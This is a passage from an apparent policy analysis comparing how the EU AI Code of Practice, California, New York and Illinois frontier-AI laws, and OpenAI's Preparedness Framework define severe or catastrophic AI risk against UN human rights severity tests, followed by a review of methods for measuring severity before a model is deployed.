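| Asymmetric impact | Contributing | None | Compares the number of causes with the size of the effect |

None of the nine characteristics in the Code's appendix specifically covers scale, the gravity of the harm to the person affected. A provider can consider scale under "significant impact", and the Code's instruction to interpret the appendix in light of severity supports doing so. But a provider could work through all nine characteristics without asking how the harm would affect any individual.

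Irremediability fits the Code better, because it is fairly close to the Code's description of reversal, which covers changes that need "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate". However, reversal is only a contributing characteristic, so it can strengthen the case that a risk is systemic but does not appear able to make up for a missing essential characteristic. The Code doesn't expressly state that a risk needs all three essential characteristics, though the word "essential" implies it and each of them comes from the legal definition.

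The two approaches differ most in how many criteria a risk must meet. Under the UN guide, a harm can be severe if it meets just one test, but under the Code a risk can be excluded for failing one essential condition, however serious it is by every other measure.

Two of the three invented risks used earlier to compare ranking methods show the effect of the Code's criteria. Risk A was fatal medical advice to people with a rare disease. A more capable model would probably make fewer such errors, so the risk is hardly specific to advanced capabilities, and there may be too few patients to affect the EU market. Risk C was a government that identifies anonymous critics by their writing style. Models may well get better at this as they advance, a product could spread the ability quickly, and the effect on free expression is easy to foresee. The criteria would therefore favour assessing C and leaving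 out A, although both are severe under the severity tests and A is worse for each person affected.

Risk B, in which advertisers infer shopping habits from users' chats, may or may not count as a systemic risk. It has enormous reach, but a much weaker model could probably make the same inferences.

The Code is also broader than a human rights test in some respects. Its examples include animal welfare, which a severity test based only on human rights could miss entirely, and environmental damage that may not yet affect any person.

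Specificity is a sensible guide to who should assess a risk. The drafters wrote the safety chapter for a small group of providers, and it makes sense to give those companies the questions that only they can answer. Only the provider can test an unreleased model for dangerous knowledge of pathogens, whereas a recruitment firm can test its own product for bias. But specificity is a poor guide to how much a risk matters to the people it threatens, and the Code has no separate step for assessing that.

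### How discrimination left the required list

The drafters published three drafts before the final Code, and discrimination was on the required list in two of them.

| Text | Required risks | Discrimination | Sexual images made without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Six | Required if large-scale and illegal | Open question |
| December 2024 | Five | Required if large-scale and illegal | Signatories must consider it |
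| March 2025 | Four | For "potential consideration" | For "potential consideration" |
| July 2025 | Four | An example to draw upon | An example to draw upon |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six systemic risks in short, broad entries: cyber offence, weapons, loss of control, the use of models to automate AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The drafters asked for help deciding which criteria make a risk systemic and how the list should treat intimate images and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

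This draft described the nature of a risk partly by its "probability-severity ratio", which distinguished, for instance, unlikely disasters from frequent minor harms. It did not mention reversibility. All later versions dropped the ratio.

In December the drafters merged automated AI research into loss of control, which they renamed "loss of human oversight" for one draft. They kept discrimination but defined it more carefully, as illegal discrimination that arises from a model's own tendencies, for example when organisations use models widely in high-stakes automated decisions or when many products inherit the same pattern. The definition excluded deliberate misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression. The hiring example fits this definition almost exactly, so under the December text every signatory would have had to assess it.

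The third draft came out on 11 March, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Discrimination was the only required risk it dropped from the previous draft. The drafters said they wanted to focus the list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They said some of the other risks they had considered were serious, but would be better addressed by other parts of the AI Act and by other laws, including the GDPR and the Digital Services Act. CDT disputes that these laws fill the gap.

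The explanation about specificity is weaker than it looks, because the December draft had already listed specificity among the considerations the drafters used to choose the required risks, and discrimination was one of the risks they chose. The legal definition did not change over the next three months, yet the same experts reached the opposite conclusion about discrimination. This suggests that the definition leaves a good deal to judgment. The explanation about other laws is easier to follow. It concerns how to divide work between regulators and does not imply that discrimination is mild.

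The March draft made tiers mandatory only for the required risks, after stakeholders commented that tiers might not suit other risks. It also required any added risk to be reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

The final Code followed on 10 July 2025, according to CSET. It was slightly stricter about optional risks than the March draft. The draft had offered the examples for potential consideration, but under the final Code signatories "will draw upon" them. The final Code also made tiers the normal method for every identified risk, with an exception for risks that are not specified.

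In another respect, the final version moved further from the severity tests. The March draft listed six considerations together, including specificity, significant impact and whether effects were "difficult or impossible to reverse". The July text divided them into essential and contributing characteristics, and made difficulty of reversal a contributing one. It also changed the essential characteristic of significant impact to mean an impact on the Union market, whereas the March draft had said that "resulting harm can have large-scale negative effects". The new wording is closer to the Act but no longer uses the word "harm".

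### Practice since August 2025

The required list appears not to have changed since the duties began to apply. By February 2026 the Code had 29 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter on EU digital rules. That month the AI Office set up a taskforce of signatories, which it chairs, to help them apply the Code consistently. On 17 July the taskforce discussed how to implement particular safety measures, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The taskforce could be a good place to settle what "specific to" means, although a loose reading would burden its own members.

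Official guidance could go further, because it would also reach companies that have not signed the Code. The AI Office raised this possibility in a note to the December 2024 draft, writing that parts of the list might belong in its own guidelines because all providers must interpret systemic risk in the same way. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes Commission guidelines on high-risk systems, transparency and which general-purpose AI the Act covers, but none on how to distinguish systemic risks from other risks.

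The chairs recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. A two-year cycle would put the first review in summer 2027.

Unofficial guidance has tended to focus on catastrophic risks. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published a template for the safety framework that each signatory must write. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the Code but is written from the viewpoint of a developer that wants to address "potential catastrophic risks". A company that used it would start with the most extreme dangers and would have to decide for itself to add discrimination or privacy risks. However, the template is weak evidence of what signatories do. METR notes that it may not fully follow the Code or reflect METR's own idea of a good framework.

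A signatory's framework can show only part of how the company treats rights. It sets out the company's general process and tiers, but the Code does not require it to list the risks that the company considered and rejected for a particular model.

That information is more likely to be in the Model Report, which the provider sends to the AI Office for each model. The report must describe how the provider identified risks across all five types, including fundamental rights, and justify its conclusions about the risks it found to be systemic. The Code does not as clearly require the provider to give reasons for each risk it ruled out. But a signatory must keep track of its "key decisions" and show them to the AI Office on request, and a decision to exclude discrimination would reasonably count as one.

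The public is entitled to much less. A signatory publishes a summary of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the assessment results at a high level. If the signatory has decided that discrimination is not a systemic risk, the summary may have no result to describe, and a rejected job applicant would have no way to learn that the signatory had considered the risk.

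## Catastrophic harm in US state laws and company frameworks

The EU Code names four risks that every signatory must assess, but sets no minimum number of victims for any of them. Lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois have instead written definitions that cover a risk only if it could do a minimum amount of damage and the model could cause that damage in one of three listed ways.

### One definition in three states

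California's SB 53 came first. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, a "catastrophic risk" has to meet all of these conditions:

- The risk is "foreseeable and material".
- The model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property.
- All of that harm would come from a single incident.
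- In that incident, the model would do one of three things. It would give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Or, without meaningful human oversight, it would carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it would evade the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere and from lawful activity by the federal government. It also excludes harm done in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as lost property.

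The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same numbers, causes and exclusions, as does the Senate version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definition Illinois finally adopted "virtually identical" to the other two.

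California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). On 27 March 2026, New York's governor signed the amendment that gave the RAISE Act its present form, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois followed in July. The Illinois law is the only one of the three that requires an outside audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

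| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours (Senate's version) |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

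The strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise the results of its assessments when it releases a new model. The framework must cover weapons even if the company believes its models are harmless. But the company decides what level of capability is dangerous, and the framework doesn't have to cover discrimination or privacy.

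### What the threshold counts and misses

Under the UN guide, a harm can be severe because it is grave, widespread or impossible to remedy fully. Except for property damage, the state laws require death or serious injury to a minimum number of victims. Their definition does not include whether the harm can be remedied. The events in this table are invented.

| Event | State definition | Severity tests |
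|---|---|---|
| A terrorist kills 51 people with a nerve agent after expert-level help from a model | Counts | Severe |
| 60 patients with a rare disease die after a model gives each of them bad advice | Does not count | Severe |
| A model exposes the psychiatric records of 10,000 people in one leak | Almost certainly does not count | Severe for many of them |
| A gang directs a model, step by step, in a cyberattack on a hospital, and 60 patients die | Probably does not count | Severe |
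| A model acting alone destroys $1.1 billion of research satellites | Counts | Perhaps no human rights harm at all |

The deaths of the 60 patients with a rare disease do not meet the state test for catastrophic harm, for two reasons. The patients die after separate conversations, so no single incident kills more than 50 people, and bad medical advice is not one of the named causes. If one wrong answer entered a hospital's software and killed all 60 in a night, the deaths would still not qualify because of their cause.

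Whether SB 53 covers the hospital attack depends on its cause. The attack causes enough deaths in one incident, but SB 53 covers cyberattacks only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The EU Code is broader here because its cyber risk includes help for human attackers.

The kind of harm is the obstacle for the leaked records. Nobody has died, and the leak could meet the property threshold only if a court treated the records as property worth more than $100,000 per person. SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury", so a lawyer could argue that it includes psychological injury, but the model would still have to cause it in one of the three named ways. If the model exposed 10,000 people one at a time, the single-incident condition would also exclude the harm.

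The loss of the satellites meets the definition even if nobody relied on them and an insurer pays for replacements within a year. In that case, a human rights assessment might find no victim.

The state definition also differs from the Guiding Principles in excluding lawful federal activity. Suppose a US agency uses a model to identify anonymous critics by their writing style, and some lose their jobs or are jailed. The definition probably wouldn't cover these harms, because they are neither death nor injury. But if the surveillance was lawful, the exclusion would apply regardless of how many people it hurt. The Guiding Principles start from internationally recognised rights, which a government can violate while obeying its own law.

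#### When many harms make one incident

An earlier draft of SB 53 allowed more to count as one event. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also gives the figure of 100. A later analysis by the same committee has the final wording, which sets the figure at 50 people and refers only to "a single incident".

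Legislators therefore halved the number of victims required but narrowed what counts as a single event. Suppose an AI agent defrauds 100,000 people of $11,000 each, or $1.1 billion in total. Under the earlier wording, the fraud would have counted as one scheme. Under the final wording, a developer could point to the deleted words and argue that the fraud was 100,000 separate incidents.

The laws set a lower threshold for the scale of harm once an incident has happened. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which includes a loss of control over a model that injures just one person, so the laws cover some individual victims after the event, as the EU Code does. But the reporting rule applies to only a few kinds of incident, and probably not to a chatbot that encouraged one user to harm himself.

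Adding a missing hazard may also be slow. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers every year, but it is not required to review the definition of catastrophic risk. Starting in 2028, the office that administers New York's law can recommend changes to any part of it.

### How OpenAI chooses which risks to track

Companies had lists like these before the states did. In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks, and the law made the practice compulsory.

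OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in its second version of April that year, sets out how the company selects the capabilities it watches most closely. OpenAI tests these "Tracked Categories" before each release the framework covers, and prepares safeguards in case a model crosses a threshold. A capability qualifies if it creates a risk that meets all five criteria:

1. *Plausible.* OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
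2. *Measurable.* OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe.* The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. *Net new.* Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and without frontier AI.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable.* People would feel the harm at once, or it would be inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy it.

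Three areas qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research.

OpenAI's fifth criterion also includes irremediability, but with a different meaning. In the Guiding Principles, irremediability concerns the position victims are in after a remedy. OpenAI's meaning is closer to whether anyone could still prevent the damage after the triggering event. A sudden harm also meets the criterion, even if the company could fully repair it.

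The Guiding Principles have no equivalent of measurability or novelty. A harm is no less severe because it is hard to test for or because it already occurred in 2021. These extra tests can lead a company to stop tracking a severe harm. In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks out of its tracked group and into "Research Categories", which it studies but does not test in the same way. It explained that much of the expertise is classified, that physical barriers such as access to fissile material are high, and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. Few harms are more severe than a nuclear explosion, so severity cannot have been the reason for the move.

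In the same update, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported this as the company no longer seeing mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would continue to prohibit political manipulation, investigate misuse, and study bias and users' emotional wellbeing. OpenAI may therefore still address a risk it does not track, but that risk does not trigger the framework's tests and release conditions.

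The model that can identify anonymous critics nearly qualifies, but it fails on severity because OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, and imprisonment is none of these. The path to harm is plausible, testers can measure how often the model names the right author, the ability may well be new at that cost, and a critic cannot get back years spent in prison. Hiring bias is also easy to measure, but it would fail on severity too unless its economic cost was enormous.

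#### Other developers

OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source of its five criteria. According to Raman and colleagues, the frameworks that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had in 2024 covered largely the same risks: weapons, cyber-attacks and models that act autonomously. Some also addressed persuasion and, to some extent, deception. The companies may have reached the same conclusion independently, but they also read and borrow from each other's documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

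### Two frameworks at one company

The April 2025 version still appears to be in force. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026. But the company still relied on it on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which announced that the Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two thresholds. OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, shows no replacement among its posts from October and early November.

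Since May 2026, OpenAI has also had a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its obligations under SB 53 and the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for its own approach. The two use very different thresholds. The new framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, in line with California law. A cyber-attack that could kill 300 people would be severe enough for the new framework but not for the Preparedness Framework.

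The legal document covers the four risks that the EU Code specifies. One is manipulation, so a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list, the Code required the company to cover a version of it again. The effect so far is limited. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks but describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory". It sets no risk tiers for manipulation and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

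This document is also OpenAI's public summary of the framework it keeps under the Code. The Code lets signatories add other systemic risks to the required ones, but OpenAI has added none at the framework level. It may still consider discrimination or privacy when it assesses a particular model, but the summary lists only the required risks.

### The case for a narrow list

Supporters of these lists do not usually claim that other harms are unimportant. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention "commensurate with their magnitude", and that its wider safety work addresses many less severe ones. OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, makes reducing the most severe risks the primary goal of any frontier safety framework. Mary Edly-Allen, the senator behind the Illinois law, spoke of acting "before a preventable catastrophe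 occurs" in a statement in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

The best argument for focusing on catastrophic harms is that developers can't rely on learning from them afterwards. If a model gives biased marks to job applicants, researchers can find the pattern in its results, applicants can complain, and the developer can correct the next version. But correcting the next version would not undo a pandemic that a model helped someone start. OpenAI notes that past releases are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new risks may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. On this view, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* uses the five criteria to identify the dangers a company has to prepare for before any harm occurs.

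Narrow lists also make duties clearer. A company can tell from SB 53 which three causes its framework has to address, and because the definition is nearly the same in all three states, one framework can cover most of what they require. A measurable threshold also gives outsiders something to check. OpenAI had said in advance what a model at the Critical level could do, so when it classified Astra as Critical, people could ask whether the promised safeguards were ready. No comparable public statement defines when a model's effect on privacy becomes unacceptable.

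Comparing companies is harder, however. The state laws let each developer define its own capability thresholds, so two firms could test for the same danger against different thresholds. The Illinois audit will check whether a company complied with the law's requirements, including that it follow its own framework, but compliance does not show that the framework is demanding enough.

The argument from scarce expertise is strong for only some work. Biologists who can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen are rare, and having them read CVs would waste their skills. But the people who study hiring bias are mostly not biologists, so assessing that risk need not take experts away from assessing pathogen risk. The two assessments do compete for money, computing power and time before a release.

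Other laws may also cover harms that the lists leave out. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and bills, which focus on bias, discrimination and consumer deception. Leaving those harms to other laws is reasonable where such laws exist and apply to the developer of the underlying model. A law that binds only employers would not require the developer to test the model for bias.

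### Published objections

Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that companies risk focusing on specialised and sometimes futuristic dangers while neglecting harms that models already cause. They say that sorting risks by capability leaves out slow effects on society, such as large-scale discrimination and the decline of democratic norms. Their own definition of an intolerable risk includes severe harm to human rights and covers eight categories, including discrimination, socioeconomic disruption, and "toxicity", which includes sexual images made without consent.

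Their November 2024 draft set thresholds only for dangerous capabilities that people could misuse. They widened it after workshops and after reading the second draft of the EU Code, which still had discrimination on its required list. The paper recommends setting thresholds for social harms too, with input from many groups and with qualitative evidence where quantitative data are poor.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable risks. This limit is a problem even for someone who cares only about catastrophes, because the first sign of a new danger may be something nobody has yet described or learned to test for.

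Neither objection addresses another weakness in the argument about learning from mistakes, which is that it treats a harm as correctable if society can recover and do better next time. After a chatbot contributes to a suicide, the developer can improve the model to protect the next user, but this does nothing for the person who died. The Guiding Principles define irremediability from that person's position. If the reason for assessing a risk in advance is that nobody can undo the harm, that reason applies to one death as well as to 51. A threshold of 50 people needs a separate justification, such as the cost of assessing every risk that could kill someone.

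## Measuring severity in a model before anyone uses it

OpenAI closely tracks only the dangers it can measure. A duty based on severity would also require measurements. An assessor at a mine can count the houses below a dam and ask the families what they would lose, but a model provider has to make its first assessment before most of the products that will use the model exist.

The UN human rights office's B-Tech project on technology companies expects companies to consider how other people's use of a product could harm human rights, even when many institutions and individuals can use it "at scale, almost anywhere" (*Identifying human rights risks related to end-use*, 2020). BSR's *Human Rights Assessments in the Decisive Decade* describes the interplay between a product's design and its real-life use as a significant challenge. The challenge continues after release, because a company can't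 easily detect misuse while respecting its users' privacy.

### The model, the product and the route to a remedy

A provider can measure some parts of the severity of hiring bias before its model has any customers. It can collect model-level evidence by giving the model thousands of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the marks.

How much the gap in marks matters depends on the product. One recruitment tool might show the mark to a manager who reads every CV anyway, while another might automatically reject the bottom half of applicants. The number of applicants depends on which employers buy the tool. The provider has use-level evidence about these things only for the customers and uses it already knows about.

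A rejected applicant can recover the lost chance only if she finds out that software rejected her and a tribunal or regulator acts before someone else has settled into the job. This depends on institutions outside both companies, and no test of the model can show whether it will happen.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how far evidence from testing a model on its own can differ from evidence from people using it. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each one. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. They randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home.

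When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Those participants included one in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time, less often than the control group did.

Some of the loss occurred because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. More was lost because people did not pick the right suggestion from those the model offered. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

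Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. In another test, a language model played the patient in place of the participants. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results were only weakly related to the real ones.

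All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. But the study shows that a provider can collect some use-level evidence before release by recruiting people to try a use it already expects. A provider could not do this for every use, and a recruit describing an invented headache may behave differently from a frightened patient.

### Five models write headlines

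*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) is the most direct attempt to turn the severity tests into measurements of a model. (Vyoma Raman, the lead researcher, is not the Raman who led the work on intolerable risk thresholds.) Assessors first choose a task in which a model could harm people's rights, then design metrics for scale, scope and likelihood, and finally judge what the results mean for each right.

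The researchers chose headline writing because newsrooms already use language models for it and many readers see only the headline. They used news reports of Donald Trump's false claim, in a September 2024 presidential debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating residents' pets. A model that repeated the claim without correcting it could harm readers' access to information and encourage hostility towards Haitians.

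The researchers collected one article from each of 14 outlets, ranging from left of centre to right-wing: six national, four international and three local, plus *The Haitian Times*. They asked five models to write headlines, using 12 versions of the instruction. The versions varied in whether they asked for Associated Press style, whether they asked for a summary, and whether they asked for a "clear, unbiased" headline, a "factual, informative" one or neither. They left out a sixth model, Grok, because it rarely produced coherent headlines.

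Two of the researchers labelled 120 of the models' headlines and the 14 originals by hand. Their agreement averaged 0.802 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They then used keywords to label the full set automatically, and these labels matched the human ones 78.6% of the time.

The metrics for access to information worked as follows:

- **Scale:** whether the headline corrected the claim explicitly, for example by calling it false, corrected it implicitly, for example by calling it "debunked", or did not correct it.
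- **Likelihood:** the share of headlines in each of those groups.
- **Scope:** how often an uncorrected headline named the people targeted, with words such as "Haitian" or "migrant".

Across the five models, 53.3% of headlines corrected the claim explicitly, 28.2% did so implicitly and 18.5% did not correct it. The last column of this table is the product of the two columns before it and gives the share of each model's headlines that named the ethnic group without correcting the claim.

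| Model | Explicit correction | Implicit correction | No correction | Uncorrected headlines that named the ethnic group | Share of all headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65.8% | 20.4% | 13.8% | 72.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 30.8% | 12.8% | 51.9% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.0% | 32.4% | 17.7% | 71.8% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.3% | 30.5% | 23.3% | 62.9% | 14.7% |
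| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.2% | 27.0% | 24.8% | 69.1% | 17.1% |

Claude made the most explicit corrections, but when it failed to correct the claim, it named the ethnic group more often than any other model did. Raman and colleagues conclude that its failures were rarer but greater in scope, which is true of each failure. But because Claude failed less often, it produced fewer uncorrected references to Haitians across all its headlines than every other model except GPT-4o. A provider could make its model look better or worse by choosing whether to publish the figure per failure or the figure for all headlines.

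GPT-4o had the lowest share of uncorrected headlines, one percentage point below Claude. About a fifth of the automatic labels were wrong, so that gap is too small to rank the two. The 12-point gap between GPT-4o and Llama is more convincing. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures illustrate the method and do not describe current models.

#### What the metrics capture

The metric for scope records whether a headline singles out a vulnerable group, which Kernell and Veiberg would treat as part of scale. Under the Guiding Principles, scope is the number of people affected. To estimate it that way, an assessor would need to know how many people read the headlines and how many Haitians live where those readers do.

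The metric for scale is also rough. Among the researchers' examples of uncorrected headlines, one repeats the claim about pets, and another is about a mayor managing a growing Haitian population and does not mention pets. Both get the worst grade, although the first is plainly more harmful.

Human editors failed the same test fairly often. On a plain reading, at least four of the 14 original headlines (those from Fox, the *Columbus Dispatch*, the *Toledo Blade* and Russia Today) contain no correction. A failure rate of 18.5% therefore doesn't show how much harm a model would add in a newsroom. To measure that, an assessor would have to compare the model's headlines with those the newsroom would otherwise have published.

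For freedom of thought, the researchers placed each headline on a left-to-right political scale and compared it with the original. The models significantly strengthened the original's lean in 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%. They also named the ethnic group much more often than the original headlines.

In the last stage, the researchers gave each right an overall grade:

| Right | Scale | Scope | Likelihood | Remediability |
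|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Medium | High | Medium | Limited |
| Freedom of thought | High | Medium | High | Limited |

The likelihood grades are hard to derive from the numbers. Raman and colleagues grade failure to correct the claim, at 18.5%, as medium, but they grade the risk to freedom of thought as high although political shifts were rare. The frequent naming of Haitians may explain the difference, but they set no cut-off points, so another team could give different grades to the same results. They acknowledge that metrics alone do not establish a risk to human rights, and that theirs may need substantial changes for use in medicine, law or education. Their method still lets readers see both the measurement and the judgement, unlike BSR's study of Lantern.

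### From test results to likelihood and scale

A failure rate is only part of likelihood. Raman and colleagues recommend combining it with how often people use the model for the task. Before release, a provider can only forecast that frequency.

The choice of unit also matters because, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, the same harm can look improbable per interaction and very probable per year. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a million. If people have ten million conversations with it a year, about ten will contain dangerous advice, and at least one is almost certain to.

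Rare failures may not appear in tests. If a provider runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no dangerous answer, the estimated probability of one is zero under one statistical approach. Gasiola and colleagues warn that this rewards companies for testing less, since a company that collects little data will observe few harms. They call it "risk hacking" when a company chooses whichever interpretation suits it, and they recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations.

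It would be better for the provider to report the 3,000 clean tests as an upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers. By a standard statistical rule, it could be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000, which still allows for up to 10,000 dangerous answers over ten million conversations. This limit holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones, and the work of Bean and colleagues is a good reason to doubt that they will.

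Scale is hard to measure for different reasons. Gasiola and colleagues note that many interferences with rights leave no visible trace, that people value the same loss differently, and that no unit suits every right. Money could serve as a unit, but it can mislead. An EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the European Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. If 100 million users each suffered a similar breach, the total would be €40 billion, but the harm to each user would be no graver. Gasiola and colleagues favour ordinal grades instead.

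Providers might use a second model to grade the severity of thousands of outputs. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) describes a small check of this approach. Researchers instructed one model to write scenarios of low, medium or high severity, then had GPT-4.1 grade them. GPT-4.1 graded nearly all the high-severity scenarios as high, but most of the low-severity ones as medium. Either it overrated mild harm or the first model wrote scenarios that were more severe than intended. When deciding which risks need a full assessment, overrating mild harm is the safer error, because it would add work without missing grave harms. But the check only compared GPT-4.1's grades with the severity levels the first model was told to write, and neither is evidence of how people would experience the harm.

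### Why remediability resists measurement

Raman and colleagues left remediability out of their metrics because it depends on what the person or organisation using the model can do after the harm, not on the output. They considered it only when interpreting the results. They reasoned that an editor might catch a false headline before publication, but readers who see it on social media may never see a correction.

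The same output can therefore be remediable in one place and irremediable in another. Suppose two countries use one model to help decide benefit claims, and it wrongly rejects the same claim in both. The first country has an appeal office that restores payments within a week. In the second, an appeal takes two years, and by then the claimant has lost her home. A test of the model would give the same results for both countries.

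Some assessors give remediability a number anyway. A worked example from MediaLaws (2025), a journal of media law, scores a system called LoanLens before deployment. For each of nine rights, it averages the intensity of the harm with the "effort of remediation" to get a severity level. The effort score is 2 for all nine, from human dignity to property and family life, so it doesn't distinguish between them. It also lowers the severity level, so that harm to dignity has an intensity of 10 but a severity of only 6. This conflicts with the rule that a harm can be severe on one test alone.

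Legislators could presume that a harm is hard to reverse instead of measuring whether it is. When the Commission considers adding a use to the AI Act's high-risk list, Article 7 bars it from treating harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) calls this too rigid, because action suited to the context can reverse some of these harms. The presumption is a sensible precaution when nobody knows what remedies people will have. But if a regulator used it to select model risks, and a risk had to meet only one severity test, nearly every risk to rights would qualify.

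A model's knowledge of remedies would not help much either. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can reason about human rights law, including what remedies to propose. In a pilot on the right to water, leading models scored about 50% to 57% overall. A model with a perfect score could advise a victim well, but the victim would still need a court or company willing to act.

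A provider can examine its own ability to limit the damage. It knows whether it can withdraw the model, whether it keeps records that could identify the people affected, and whether it has a complaints channel that outsiders can use. Lacking any of these is good evidence that victims might not be restored to the position they were in before the harm, though having them all does not show that victims would be.

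### Asking experts to judge severity

When a risk's severity can't be measured, a provider or regulator can ask experts to judge it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 specialists from 37 countries compared 24 kinds of AI risk. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

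For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity over the next five years. The scale covers ten areas of harm, three of which appear here in shortened form.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Human and civil rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Limited restrictions at most |
| Minor | Severe injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant or severe restrictions on thousands of people |
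| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major or widespread violations affecting thousands |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations affecting hundreds of thousands or millions |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Abolition of rights, or a catastrophe affecting millions across continents |

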